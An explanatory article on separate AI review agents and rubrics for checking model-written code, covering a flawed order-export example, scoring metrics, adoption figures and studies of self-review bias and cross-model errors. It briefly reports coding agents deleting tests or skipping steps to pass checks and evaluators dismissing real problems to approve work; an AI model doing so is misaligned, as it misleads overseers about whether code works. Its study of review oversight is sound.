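# Separate AI review agents with rubrics for checking model-written code, and how well they catch security, scalability and maintainability defects

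## Code review, defects and how a reviewer is scored

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes live. For most of the history of software, that reader was a colleague. Now it is often a review agent, a language model instructed to read the change and report what is wrong with it, usually with tools for searching the surrounding code. Another language model, called the author model, may well have written the change. Some teams give the review agent a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging the change, and others just tell it to look for problems.

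GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, organises review around the pull request. A developer or a coding model submits a proposed change, reviewers comment on it, and someone with the right permissions merges it into the main code or rejects it. Reviewers work mostly from the diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. Because diffs are compact, they are quick to read but also easy to misread. A line can look fine in the diff but be wrong because of something in a file the change doesn't touch.

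Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, sort the AI products on GitHub by role. Devin, OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests, while CodeRabbit, Sourcery and PR-Agent comment on them line by line. Copilot and Codex do both.

Before a reviewer looks at a pull request, it normally goes through automatic checks. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and check the results against expected ones. Static analysers read the code without running it and match it against fixed rules, such as one that forbids putting a visitor's text straight into a database command. Both checks cost little to run and are repeatable. A review agent doesn't replace them, but it is useful for finding faults that nobody has written a test or rule for. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst interviewed for *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner,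 2026), advises companies to treat AI review as one layer alongside testing, security scanning and human review, with the mix depending on how risky the change is.

### An order export that passes its tests

Suppose an online shop asks a coding model for a new endpoint (a web address that a program answers) from which customers can download their orders as a spreadsheet file. The model writes this, in Python:

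```python
@app.get("/accounts/<int:account_id>/orders.csv")
@login_required
def export_orders(account_id):
    orders = db.all(
        "SELECT id, placed_on FROM orders WHERE account_id = ?", account_id)
    settled = db.all(
        "SELECT order_id FROM billing_ledger WHERE account_id = ? AND state = 3",
        account_id)
    paid = {row.order_id for row in settled}
    lines = ["order,date,total,paid"]
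    for order in orders:
        total = db.value(
            "SELECT SUM(price * quantity) FROM order_items WHERE order_id = ?", order.id)
        lines.append(f"{order.id},{order.placed_on},{total},{order.id in paid}")
    return csv_response(lines)
```

The second line rejects anyone who has not logged in. The function then fetches the account's orders, works out which of them the customer has paid for, adds up the price of each one and returns a line of text per order. The model also supplies three tests, which check that a logged-in customer downloads the right file, that a visitor who has not logged in gets an error, and that an account with no orders produces only the header row. All three tests pass, but the code still has three defects.

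The most urgent is a security defect, a flaw that lets someone read, change or do what they should not. The code takes the account number from the web address and checks that the requester has logged in, but not that the account is theirs. Customer 1041 can therefore change the number to 1042 and download a stranger's orders. The tests miss this because every logged-in test user requests their own account. A test that logs in as 1041, requests 1042 and expects a refusal would expose the flaw, but an author model that omitted the check is likely to omit the test as well. Such flaws are fairly common in real software. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions that NOVA, a system from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found access-control flaws in open-source projects, and notes that these flaws can exist in software that appears to work normally.

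The loop contains a scalability defect, which makes code too slow or too expensive to run as data or traffic grows. For every order, the function sends the database a separate query and waits for the reply. A test account with three orders needs five queries, too few for anyone to notice a delay. A wholesale customer with 20,000 orders needs 20,002. At two milliseconds each, that takes 40 seconds, long enough for many web servers to cut the request off. A single query could add up all the orders. Ordinary tests miss the defect because they compare outputs, and the output here is correct at any size. Catching it takes a test with a large account and a time limit, or one that counts queries.

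The export also reads `billing_ledger`, a private table in the shop's billing module, and relies on `state = 3` meaning "paid". This is a maintainability defect, which means the code behaves correctly today but has become harder to understand or change. The general term is coupling, the degree to which one part of a program depends on the inner workings of another. The billing team is free to renumber the states in its private table, but if it does, the export will start marking paid orders as unpaid. A test of today's behaviour won't reveal the defect because the export still works correctly.

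A static analyser would probably let all of this through too, because the queries pass the account number to the database as a separate parameter, as the usual security rules require. A general-purpose rule cannot encode that each account in this shop has one owner, or that one table is off limits. Some teams write such rules themselves, usually after the first accident.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a May 2026 guide for human reviewers, describes similar faults: missing permission checks on paths that the tests never reach, timing faults that surface only at scale, and new helper functions that duplicate existing ones. It also warns that passing tests can be misleading, because some coding agents respond to failed automatic checks by removing the tests or skipping a step to get a pass. The guide offers practical advice and gives no rates for any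 of these problems.

A review agent could in principle find all three faults in the order export. If every neighbouring endpoint calls a function that confirms ownership of the account, a reviewer that has read those files should notice the omission. Reading other files also helps a reviewer avoid false warnings. Pogorelec describes a case in which one Copilot reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, and another could drop the warning because a separate file already handled missing products. According to GitHub's guide, Copilot's reviews catch inconsistent style, obvious logic errors, missing error handling and mismatched types, but people are still needed for judgements that depend on facts not written down in the repository. By that description, Copilot might well overlook the missing ownership check and the billing table.

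### Precision, recall and F1

A finding is any defect that a reviewer reports, whether or not the defect is real. To score a reviewer, researchers need a set of code changes whose defects they already know, or think they know. Those defects are the ground truth, and researchers disagree on how to compile them. The findings must then be matched to the known defects, often by another language model, called the LLM judge.

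Take a set of changes that holds 40 defects. The reviewer posts 50 findings, of which 20 are right, each about a different defect. Precision is the share of the findings that are right, and recall is the share of the defects that the reviewer finds:

- precision = 20 / 50 = 40%
- recall = 20 / 40 = 50%
- F1 = 2 × (0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 + 0.50) ≈ 0.44

A developer who works through this reviewer's comments wastes effort on three out of every five, and the reviewer still misses half of the defects. Low precision uses up developers' attention, and after enough false alarms they stop reading the comments. Low recall is easier to overlook because missed defects cause no immediate trouble.

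F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. An ordinary average would be easy to exploit. A reviewer that posts only two findings, both right, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. Its ordinary average is 52.5%, better than the 45% of the reviewer above, although it missed 38 of the 40 defects. Its F1 is about 0.10. A reviewer that posts 400 findings and catches 38 of the defects has a recall of 95% but an F1 of 0.17. Researchers who care more about one of the two measures use a weighted version, F-beta, which favours recall when beta is above 1 and precision when it is below 1. Neither version accounts for how serious a defect is. In the order export, a reviewer that caught only the slow loop would get the same score as one that caught only the leak of customers' data.

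A precision score can also mislead if its averaging method isn't stated. The calculation above pools all the findings, whereas *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calculates precision for each pull request and then averages the results. Suppose a reviewer posts a single correct finding on one pull request and nine findings on another, of which one is correct. Its precision is 20% when the findings are pooled and 56% when averaged by pull request.

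Zhang and colleagues scored 15 review products on public GitHub repositories between 21 March and 20 April 2026. Cubic Dev AI had the highest precision, 75.5%, with a recall of 46.6%, and CodeRabbit had the highest recall, 49.9%. These scores are for whole products, whatever models ran inside them. They counted a suggestion as right if the developer acted on it, so their precision is close to an action rate, the share of review comments that the change's author acts on.

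Newer figures come from GitHub's own tests of Copilot's review tiers, which Pogorelec reported in December 2026. In the middle tier, Balanced, 75% of comments pointed to real issues, and GitHub estimated that the tier caught 61% of the issues present. It estimated 67% for the most thorough tier, Max, which runs eight reviewers across three models, and 57% for the cheapest, Lite. Pogorelec names GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as models that GitHub tested on its benchmark, but doesn't say which models run in each tier. GitHub was evaluating its own product. Its figures also can't be compared with the spring ones to measure progress, because Zhang and colleagues measure recall against the issues that developers fixed, while GitHub measures it against its own estimate of the issues present.

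### How common AI review has become

In March 2026, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site. Usage had grown tenfold since the launch in April 2025, and more than 12,000 organisations had set Copilot to review every pull request automatically. Copilot's share excludes reviews by CodeRabbit and other competitors, so AI's total share must have been higher.

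Much of the demand comes from the amount of code. GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2025), showed 20.4% more new pull requests than the year before and about 25% more commits (saved sets of changes), while comments on issues and pull requests rose by 0.35%. Zhang and colleagues cite the last figure as growth in review comments, but GitHub's category also includes discussion of bug reports and feature requests. Even so, people wrote about as many comments as before while the amount of code grew considerably.

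The gap has probably widened since. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier. Coding agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened that September, up from 17% in March. GitHub considers this a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. Agents' pull requests are also more likely to change several files (87% versus 79% for the rest), which gives reviewers more to check.

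It is less clear how human reviewers have responded. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests by coding agents in popular repositories. Of those with any recorded review, about 59% had only agents as reviewers, 10% had only humans, and by the paper's counts the remaining 31% had both. Including the many with no recorded review, 84% had no recorded human review, although a maintainer can read and merge a change without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among repositories with agents' pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source repositories for AI research and development, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%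 between early 2024 and mid-2026. Humans still formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

Most of the evidence from inside companies comes from surveys. Kerner reports one in which LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, paid for the survey. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

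## Why the reviewer is kept separate from the author

The LeadDev respondents whose agents review their own code may do so in different ways, which the survey doesn't distinguish. One team might ask an agent to check its work before it finishes, while another might open a new conversation with the same model and give it only the diff. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells the alternative, an outside reviewer. Nashawaty, the analyst, told Kerner that AI can help with review but advised against making the agent that wrote the code its final validator.

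Most respondents (74%) said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects developers from false alarms but doesn't catch defects the tool misses. Separating the reviewer from the author is meant to catch more of those defects.

The degree of separation between author and reviewer varies. The simplest arrangement keeps both in one session, a continuous conversation in which everything, including the model's own earlier reasoning, can influence what the model writes next. Each row of the table below separates the reviewer further from the author and keeps the benefits of the rows above it.

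| Reviewer | What this removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The same session, asked to check itself | Nothing | The author's reasoning in view, and the code in the model's own turn |
| The same model in a fresh session | The author's reasoning and the conversation behind the code | The same gaps in knowledge, and any preference for its own output |
| Another model from the same company | Preference for its own output, at least in part | Much of the same training data and methods |
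| A model from another company | The first company's private data and methods | The public text and code that all the companies train on |

### How much a second reader can add

The case for a separate reviewer has two premises: authors overlook their own errors, and another reader overlooks different ones. If both are true, fewer defects survive two readings than one. How many fewer depends on how much the readers' misses overlap. If one reader misses a share a of the defects and another misses a share b, then

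both miss = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between their misses. When each reader misses 60% of the defects, this comes to 0.36 + 0.24r:

- independent errors (r = 0): both miss 36%
- partly shared errors (r = 0.5): both miss 48%
- identical errors (r = 1): both miss 60%

Out of 100 defects, the first reader misses 60. The second catches 24, 12 or none of those, depending on the correlation r. Some correlation is normal even between people, because some defects are hard for anyone to spot. The formula also ignores false alarms, and a second reader usually adds some.

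### Checking work in the same session

Research on whether models overlook their own errors began with reasoning problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. But *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that several open-weight models often corrected errors inserted into their reasoning, sometimes without mentioning it.

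A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to spot it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) distinguished these cases by placing the same error in either the model's own turn or the user's message. A model would correct the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 in the user's message but leave it uncorrected in its own turn. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, this blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning they recovered from errors in their own turn only about a third as often as from the same errors in the user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

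Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary instruction datasets contain hardly any examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake, while the data behind reasoning models is full of them. Current coding models, which train heavily on reasoning, may therefore have a smaller blind spot. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This test is closer to code review and suggests that a fresh session catches only a small share of the errors an author misses.

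Where code appears in a conversation affects how models judge it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5, to fix real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark and then rate each fix for correctness from 0 to 10. In a fresh session, a working fix outscored a broken one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the fix was in the model's previous turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. Ratings rose mainly for broken fixes. Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor giving it more room to reason made much difference.

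Using a fresh session has helped less with finding individual errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own work, each with five planted errors. Ten were Python code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Review in a fresh session reached an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference well within chance. A repeat review in the original session did worse, at 21.7%, a statistically significant difference.

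Song had originally reported a clear win over the single self-review as well. That win disappeared after a check of the records found that 92% of the findings in one self-review run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and Song excluded the run. The design probably understates the value of a fresh session, because separate sessions planted the errors, so the model reviewing in the original session was not checking mistakes it had just made. A plausible reading of these results and those of Khullar and colleagues is that a fresh session makes a model less lenient towards faults it can already detect, but does not help it detect many more.

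Very long sessions may be an exception. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol session that had spent 8.2 hours rebuilding a program called delta. Of its next 55 comparisons with the original program, 52 were about syntax highlighting, and it passed no new hidden tests over the next hour. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code compared 37 and 22 features in their first hour, against 6 for the old session, and passed new tests within half an hour. On two other projects, the old session kept improving and the fresh one's early lead was only about half a point. These sessions were writing code, but a reviewer that is given a long conversation could pick up its narrow focus too.

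### Do models favour their own code?

A common argument for using a different model as the reviewer is that models prefer their own output, but the evidence for this has weakened. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, re-examined four earlier studies in which a model chose between its own answer and another model's. A model looks biased when it prefers its own wrong answer, but it also couldn't solve that question, so its choice may be little better than a guess.

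To check whether a model's preference for its own answers was real, Roytburg and colleagues replaced its wrong answer with an equally wrong one from a different model and repeated the vote. This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance, though some real bias remained. Most of the models were from the generation of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o.

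*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models recognise their own code solutions and whether they rate them more highly. Surface style explained most of the apparent recognition. The best score for identifying which of two models wrote a solution was 82%, but for that pair, length alone could identify the author 89% of the time. On two other pairs, every model did worse than chance. Only Claude Haiku clearly favoured its own solutions, and that result did not hold up under the study's controls.

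A team can get most of the achievable impartiality by having the same model review the code in a fresh session. Switching to another model is worthwhile only if it catches different defects.

### How alike different models' errors are

Models from different companies often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on that set, and by 6.6 on a larger one with 349 models. When both models were wrong, more accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even across companies, which suggests that errors may not become more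 varied as models improve.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.77 would mean both readers miss 54% of defects, a small improvement on 60%. But neither study measured missed defects, and models that choose the same wrong option or are too optimistic about the same event won't necessarily miss the same bugs.

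*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is a closer test. It reused the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and their 150 planted errors. Claude in a fresh session found 56, and GPT-5.4, shown the same material, found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%) and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both. The formula gives a correlation of roughly 0.3, far below the forecasting figure.

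GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as two fresh Claude sessions combined (64, or 42.7%), so the benefit of adding another company's model may simply reflect that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, leaving out one piece of work where a session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that chance could explain. Claude's results also varied across three runs, with 56 errors found in the best run and 37 and 29 in the others.

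On the ten pieces of code, the fresh Claude session had a higher F1 (40.7%) than GPT-5.4, both when GPT-5.4 had the same information (29.8%) and when it also had the original request (37.2%). Song did not test these differences for significance, and used an automatic matcher to determine which findings counted, without anyone checking its results by hand.

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) reports a similar spread in one software team's real code reviews from April to June 2026. Two to four models read each change independently, and a person decided which findings were real. Coding and review took place in separate sessions. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and none found more than about 64% of the confirmed defects in the changes it reviewed.

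Stone calculates that one company's models cover 33.6% of the confirmed defects on average and two companies' models cover 57.1%. This overstates the benefit of adding a company, because it also counts defects in changes that a company's models never reviewed. Most of the models found around half of the defects in the changes they reviewed. The team never ran the same model twice on the same change, so nobody knows how many of the extra defects a second review by the same model would have found. A Claude model helped draft the list of confirmed defects, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing companies.

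In Stone's data, separate Claude Opus sessions reviewed some of the code that a Claude Opus model had written. They missed defects that other companies' models caught, but they also found six that no other reviewer did, including the most serious ones that the rest of the panel had missed. A reviewer can evidently be useful even when it shares a model with the author.

### When the reviewer is weaker than the author

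The formula treats every extra reader as a gain. In practice a poor reviewer can do harm, as Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They used 116 medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. One model wrote a solution. Then a reviewer, either the same model or the other one, read the problem and the solution and returned a final program, without being able to run anything. The share of programs that passed the hidden tests was as follows:

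| Author | No review | Review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably, so self-review in a separate call can be worthwhile. Claude improved them further, fixing 26 failing solutions and breaking 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13, often by discarding a sound approach and starting again. In both pairings the reviewer came from a different company than the author, but only the stronger model helped. Even with Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's work, the result was no better than letting Claude write the program alone.

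Part of the damage comes from the experiment's design, since the reviewer had to return a program. A review agent that only posts comments can't break working code by itself, although an author model that accepts every comment might still break it. The reviewer's strength mattered in Song's trial too, where Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, had an F1 of 24.0% when it saw the original request, below Claude's score for checking its own work.

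Newer models still have this problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to each accept or reject 2,180 finished pieces of code. Half of the pieces were wrong, and each wrong piece had a correct counterpart written by the same model for the same request. The reviewers were not told which model had written each piece. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

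As reviewers, the Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Every model reviewed code written by all ten models, including its own, so using a reviewer from a different company did not eliminate these errors.

That is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect ratings that Khullar and colleagues recorded in fresh sessions. The difference probably comes from the code, because their models wrote each fix in a single step, while Cuadron and Gupta's author models could run the code and write tests before submitting it as finished. The remaining errors had therefore already got past a fairly careful author. Reviewers in real pipelines often face similar code, but their job is usually to list specific defects, and a review can contain useful findings even if its overall verdict is wrong.

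Outside information did help. In the main part of their study, Cuadron and Gupta had agents work through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the last. The agents completed 51% of the chains when left alone. They completed 59% when, after each failed request, they were told only that verification had failed and were given one attempt at a repair. The message came from hidden tests, which few teams have, but it gave the agents information they had not gained from rereading.

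### What a separate reviewer loses

Reviewing code in a fresh session keeps the author's justifications out of the review, but it also leaves the reviewer without the author's knowledge of what the code is for. Suppose the shop had wanted the order export for its support staff, who are allowed to open any account. The missing ownership check would then be deliberate, and a reviewer with only the diff would wrongly report it as a security defect.

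The usual approach is to give the reviewer the original request without the conversation that followed. In Song's trials, including the request made no statistically reliable difference. GPT-5.4's F1 was 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it, and a fresh Claude session's was 23.8% with it and 28.6% without. Many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a reader can spot without knowing what the user asked for, so the trials are weak evidence about defects that depend on the user's intent.

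A reviewer from another company can also lack knowledge that the author has. Of 1,995 false alarms by the outside models in Song's trial, 187 seem to have come from gaps in the reviewer's training. In 136 of those, the reviewer said that a feature or tool in Claude's work did not exist. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword without checking them by hand, so the numbers are rough.

There is also some evidence that a model can improve its own review by re-examining it, as with the self-reflection step tested on the CR-Bench-v2 benchmark. This is easier than finding faults in its own code, because the model can discard a false alarm without noticing anything new. But a second look can also make a review less precise. In Song's first trial, precision was 26.2% for a single review and 21.0% for a repeat review in the original session.

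In Anthropic's March 2026 account of building whole applications with Claude, one agent wrote the application, and a separate evaluator clicked through the running program, tested it and reported what was wrong. Before each stage of work, the two agents agreed in writing on what would count as finished and how to test it. The evaluator could therefore work from the agreed intent without having to read the author's reasoning.

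The separate evaluator was still too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable, but found this much easier than making the author critical of its own work. With Claude Opus 4.5, a game-making program built by a single agent looked fine, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The full set-up produced a playable version that cost more than 20 times as much. That set-up also included a planning agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the evaluator.

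When the engineer moved to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks the model already handled reliably, but it was still useful on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that the record button switched on and off but never captured any sound.

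## How a rubric turns criteria into a verdict

The written agreement between the two agents in Anthropic's application-building experiment was a simple rubric. Many review agents are given much less. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, gave several Claude models a single instruction, "Find all design and security defects in this code", and asked for a grade and a line number for each defect. An open request like this leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as a defect, how much each one matters and when to stop looking, and its decisions may differ each time.

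A rubric sets those choices before the review starts. Its criteria list what to check, and a scoring rule turns the reviewer's answers into a number or a decision on whether to merge. For the order export, one criterion might be "refuses a request for an account that the user does not own". A reviewer that has to answer yes or no can't skip the question, though it can still answer incorrectly.

### House rules and rubrics for a single task

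Some rubrics apply to every change in a repository. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review service, describes a file called REVIEW.md for this purpose. The service pastes the file into the instructions of every agent in a review, where it overrides the default guidance. A team can use it to define what counts as serious, list what to ignore, require evidence for certain claims and add its own checks.

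The documentation's example, for a backend service, reserves the top severity level for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or prevent a rollback. It limits minor comments to five per review and excludes anything that automatic checks already enforce. It also lists three checks for every pull request: new API routes must have an integration test, log lines must not contain email addresses, user IDs or request bodies, and database queries must stay within the requesting customer's data. The last rule covers the missing ownership check in the order export, though nobody wrote it with the export in mind. Nothing in the example covers the private billing table.

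Qodo's competing review tool reads a file of the same name, and Qodo publishes a similar example that also allows at most five minor comments. In Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, the technical lead writes the file, with separate passes for bugs, for security, and for compliance with the specification, the implementation plan and the team's design principles.

A house file can't describe what a particular change is supposed to do. That takes a rubric written for the task, with criteria such as "an account with no orders produces only the header row". The drawback is that every task needs a new rubric, though a language model can now write one for about 25 cents.

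### Criteria, weights and severity levels

A criterion should be atomic, meaning it states one property. "The export is secure and efficient" is a poor criterion because it combines several. The code checks that the user has logged in, but it doesn't check who owns the account, and it sends too many queries. A single answer can't express all that, and an answer of "no" gives the author model little idea of what to fix.

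The judge can answer each criterion with yes or no, or with a grade. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used a scale of 1 to 5 for one of the methods they compared with rubrics. A 4 meant that the code solved the core problem with minor differences from a model answer, and a 3 meant that it solved part of the problem. Two judges could agree on every fact about the code and still disagree on whether it deserved a 3 or a 4. Yes-or-no answers leave less room for such disagreement, but they don't show how badly the code fails, so an export that sends two queries too many gets the same "no" as one that sends 20,000 too many. Splitting a criterion into several smaller ones recovers some of that detail.

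In *iCodeReviewer*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2025) split individual questions too. To find integer overflows, where a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it, they asked the model whether the program uses the result somewhere dangerous, such as in deciding how much memory to allocate, and whether it checks the values first. Ordinary code then reported a defect only if the first answer was yes and the second was no. Without this step, the system's F1 fell from 64.0% to 60.2%.

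Rubrics often give each criterion a weight, which makes it possible to calculate a score where a missing permission check counts more than a missing comment. Whoever writes the rubric sets the weights before anyone reviews the code, whereas the reviewer assigns severity levels to its findings afterwards. Anthropic's service has three levels: Important for a bug to fix before merging, Nit for a minor issue, and Pre-existing for a bug that was there before the change. Severity levels suit an open search because they can describe a defect that nobody anticipated.

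### Agentic Rubrics, step by step

Raghavendra and colleagues published their method in January 2026. It scores patches (proposed changes in the form of a diff) without running them:

1. An agent receives a description of the problem and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It searches the code, reads the relevant files and traces which functions call which.
2. The agent writes criteria on four axes. *File change* covers whether the edits are small, local and sufficient. *Spec alignment* covers whether the patch does what the description asks. *Integrity* covers side effects such as weakened tests, mass renaming and new dependencies. *Runtime* covers how the program should behave when it runs.
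3. It gives each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have).
4. A separate model, the judge, receives the description, the patch and the rubric. It marks each criterion 1 if the patch satisfies it and 0 if not.

The score is the share of the total weight that the patch earns:

S = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is its mark.

To test the method, they had two open-weight models each make 16 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 judged the attempts against them. For each task, they took the highest-scoring attempt and ran the hidden tests on it. The table shows how often the chosen attempts passed, compared with other ways of choosing.

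| Way of choosing among 16 attempts | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Best on tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Best on a judge's overall verdict | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Best on an agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

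Rubrics performed best for both models and closed more than half of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. They beat the overall verdict by 3.5 and 4.0 points, or about 20 tasks out of 500. This is a narrow margin, since each percentage has a standard error of about two points.

The comparison also favors the rubric because the agent that wrote it had read the repository, while the judge giving an overall verdict saw only the description and the patch. When Sonnet 4.5 had to write the rubric from the description alone, the results fell by 4.0 points to 36.6% for Qwen3-32B and by 1.4 points to 52.8% for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, that was no better than an overall verdict, so much of the rubric's benefit there came from reading the code. Criteria written from the description alone tended to be vague, for example that the patch should modify the file that generates the HTML, whereas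 the agent with repository access named the file and the class.

The scores agreed fairly well with the hidden tests. The probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one (the ROC-AUC) was 0.886, compared with 0.5 for random scoring. Grading was also consistent. When the judge marked 100 of Sonnet 4.5's criteria five times each, its answer changed on only two.

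Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7. To find out why, the team had GPT-5 examine the failed criteria for a sample of 100 tasks, with the official fix and tests for reference. It classed 54% of the failures as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It classed the other 46% as not useful because some criteria required one particular solution, while others duplicated another criterion or contradicted the task. The split is a rough guide at best, because GPT-5 had also been the judge and was partly assessing its own work.

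One of the useful failures involved Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Saving a figure that contained a small inset chart could crash the program. A patch by Qwen3-32B stopped the crash by reporting that the inset had zero size, and it passed every test. But the inset could then appear in the wrong place in the saved image. The rubric had criteria for the inset's position and size, which the tests didn't check.

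### What a larger validation found

Choosing the best of 16 patches only requires scores that rank them roughly correctly. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) examined whether a score could also work as a measurement. They kept the four axes, the weights and the formula, but instructed the agent to write only criteria that any correct solution could satisfy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rubric for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.4, which did not see the weights, then scored 7,291 patches that fifteen coding systems had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard.

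On the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, a passing patch outscored a failing one from the same task with an average probability of 0.826. Every passing patch outscored every failing one on 109 tasks, while the ranking was no better than chance on 35. Passing patches scored 0.836 on average and failing ones 0.513, but about 18% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing patch.

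The score gap between passing and failing patches was much smaller for the better systems, at 0.480 for the weakest of the fifteen and 0.062 for the strongest. This is probably because a strong system's failing patches satisfy most of the criteria but get one important thing wrong. The small gap makes it hard to use the score to accept or reject code from a good author model. The score works better for comparing models. Ranking the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by how many tasks they solved, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

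Writing a rubric cost a median of $0.25, and judging a patch cost about half a cent. The method doesn't require setting up an environment to run the code.

Gerek and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. Item-sampling error is a fault in the list of criteria, which may omit something the task requires or include something it doesn't. Rating error is a fault in the judge's answers. They repeated both the rubric writing and the judging on 100 tasks to compare how much each varied. Judging the same patch again with the same rubric changed its score very little (a standard deviation of 0.020). Writing a new rubric caused about four times as much variation and moved the same patch's score by 0.11 on average. If one patch scores 0.75 on one rubric and another scores 0.80 on a different rubric, the difference is therefore almost no evidence of which patch is better.

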